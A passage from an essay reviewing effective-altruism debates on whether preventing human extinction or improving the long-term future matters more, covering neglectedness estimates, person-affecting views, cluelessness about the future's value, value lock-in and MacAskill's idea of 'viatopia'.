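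MacAskill also argued for work on better futures on the grounds that it is neglected. The US government values a life at about $10 million when it assesses safety measures. By that standard, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. By contrast, few people have any interest in how distant galaxies are used, and *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* estimates that around ten people work specifically on reaching near-best futures. Tremlett doubted the calculation, since officials use the $10 million figure to choose between far smaller projects.

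Several users who voted said in *Discussion Thread: Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) that they thought better futures mattered more but were much harder to bring about. One user objected in *Existential Choices Debate Week* that few projects clearly serve only one of the two aims, and that arguing in public about trading off extinction would alienate potential allies.

Preventing extinction also achieves less if other civilisations would settle space in our absence. Maxime Riché, who wrote several posts for the debate, estimated that they would recover at least 84% of the resources humanity left behind. If they used those resources as well as we would, preventing extinction would have at most 16% of its apparent value. Riché's estimate depends on a disputed approach to decision theory. MacAskill noted that such arguments could reduce the value of preventing extinction by at most a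 factor of ten.

### Survival when the future may be bad

If the value given survival is negative, raising the chance of survival lowers the expected value. At −5%, for example, going from an 80% chance of survival to certainty lowers the expected value from −4% to −5%. One voter opposed work to reduce extinction risk for this reason. When asked why they didn't try to increase the risk instead, they replied that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules such as not lying and not killing people.

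The sign can depend on how much weight suffering gets, as it does in Rozendal's asymmetric views. After allowing for moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that bads should count about four to ten times as much as equally large goods. He still leans towards pursuing very good futures over preventing astronomical suffering, partly because he expects suffering on that scale to be rarer than missed opportunities and because researchers have found it hard to identify what would prevent it.

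Michael St Jules, another guest at the symposium, took the "better futures" side because of his person-affecting view. He thinks that creating happy people does not make things better, but that if people will exist, their lives should go well. On this view, extinction would harm the billions of people alive today, while a bad future could harm astronomically more.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen challenged the first part of this view with four outcomes. Each number is a person's lifetime wellbeing, and a dash means the person never exists.

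| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cat | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

B and C have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing, so they seem equally good. C and D contain the same people and the same total wellbeing, so a utilitarian will rank them equally too. But D is A with one more happy person, Cat. If adding Cat doesn't make A better, then neither D nor B is better than A. That is hard to believe, because B replaces a miserable life with two good ones. St Jules found the example fairly compelling as an argument that no single ranking of outcomes exists, but said his ethics didn't need one.

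### Not knowing whether the future is good

In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) doubts that we have any evidence about whether the future will be good or bad overall. Experts' political forecasts become little better than chance after about five years, yet standard arguments for preventing extinction assume that lives will be good on average for 100 million years or more. If we know nothing about such distant times, every good future has an equally likely bad counterpart, so the expected value of the long-term future is zero.

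Preventing extinction would then be worth little more than the lives of people alive now. Kruus applies this to a proposal to spend $250 billion on health systems in order to lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. The original estimate assumed that such a catastrophe would cost 10¹⁶ years of life, and its most favourable figure was about 12.5 cents per year of life saved. If we count only eight billion people with 50 years each, the cost rises to about $3,100, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. (Kruus gives $32, but that calculation uses a 99% reduction in risk instead of 1%.)

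Partial ignorance is less damaging. Kruus finds that the proposal would beat the charities on most estimates if the life-years it saved had a 50.1% chance of being good on balance. Correcting the same slip raises the required chance to about 66%, assuming that the years are either all good or all bad to the same degree. For larger populations, the margin above 50% can be much smaller. With 10²⁴ future lives, a 50.00000001% chance that they are good still gives an expected value of 2 × 10¹⁴ good lives.

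Buhler (2025), in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, argues that optimism about preventing existential catastrophes depends on whether we should trust the judgement calls behind our best guesses. This is a serious problem for anyone whose case for survival relies on a tiny margin, because nobody could measure a probability that precisely.

Kruus concludes that if we have no idea whether the future's value will be positive or negative, preventing vast suffering is the only kind of existential risk reduction that keeps its astronomical importance. Other work to make a surviving civilisation better could also still matter, because raising the future's value from −0.1 to 0 is as good as raising it from 0 to 0.1. But someone who knows nothing about the distant future presumably can't predict the effects of that work either.

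### Whether influence on values can last

Extinction is permanent, whereas later generations can undo a change in values. Mogensen asked whether the case for better futures depends on lock-in, meaning that some arrangement of values or power becomes effectively permanent. Suppose a civilisation lasts for a million centuries and an improvement in its values fades by 1% per century. The improvement then does as much good as 100 centuries at full strength, a ten-thousandth of what a permanent one would do. But if the improvement has even a 1% chance of becoming permanent, that chance adds 100 times as much expected good as the fading effect.

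The same arithmetic applies to survival. If the risk of extinction stays at 1% per century, a civilisation saved today will last only about 100 centuries on average. Mogensen acknowledged that the importance of preventing extinction depends largely on the hypothesis that we are in an unusually dangerous period and will be safe afterwards. The case for preventing extinction, like the case for improving the future, therefore depends on the gains lasting.

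MacAskill thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen guessed that extinction was at least as likely as lock-in. MacAskill and Assadi describe two ways lock-in could happen. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since it can copy itself, keep backups and check its goals against earlier versions. Or groups could settle different star systems and hold them forever, if defence is easier than attack. Shorter-lived events could matter by influencing lock-in. For example, a dictator might seize power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and by then have AI that makes the regime permanent.

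They add that doubts about lasting influence would not justify Maxipok. If only extinction has permanent effects, the right goal is the survival of any civilisation that started on Earth. Preventing an AI takeover would then lose its priority, because the AI would probably continue as a civilisation of its own.

In *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, Davidmanheim (2025) makes the broader objection that we know the likely sources of extinction and some ways to reduce them, if only by not causing them, but nobody has guided a complex civilisation over thousands of years. Most attempts to do so would, on this view, help in some plausible futures and do harm in others. John replied that people could build powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals, and the philosopher Derek Shiller replied that technology may make institutions better at preserving themselves. Davidmanheim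 answered that building such agents is the familiar problem of AI alignment, and that powerful agents with simple goals would almost guarantee a terrible outcome.

Davidmanheim's objection is strong against detailed plans for the distant future but weaker against preventing a permanent dictatorship. Such a dictatorship would be bad on many moral views, and people understand its causes fairly well.

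### Moving towards a narrow target

On fussy views, even lasting influence may not be enough, because we don't know exactly what to aim for. MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself to near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. In a viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions only after careful reflection.

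A reader raised a related worry in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small island, and their own arguments suggest that the ship will probably miss. The reader, who leans towards total hedonistic utilitarianism, thought it better to improve the ship and look for better waters nearby.

Moorhouse agreed that maximising the chance of a great future could be a mistake, for example if it meant centralising power and hoping that the ruler chose well. He still thought it useful to ask whether an action makes great futures more likely, but only as a rule of thumb for finding the action with the highest expected value. He added that even the plan with the highest expected value might be wrong if it relied on a slim chance of success and would otherwise probably end badly. He hoped that aiming for a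 great future and aiming for modest improvements would mostly call for the same actions, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power.

But the two can conflict. The reader cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus's point that the nearest improvement may lead away from the ideal. For instance, letting each country claim nearby stars might prevent a war but leave no galaxies for anyone who would put them to the best use.

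In the 2025 symposium, OscarD suggested that methods for controlling AI look especially promising if the main concern is extinction, while research on the rights and welfare of digital minds looks better if the main concern is the quality of the future. Tremlett (2026) returned to the second concern in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, proposing a debate on whether a world in which AI goes well for humans would, by default, also go well for other sentient beings.
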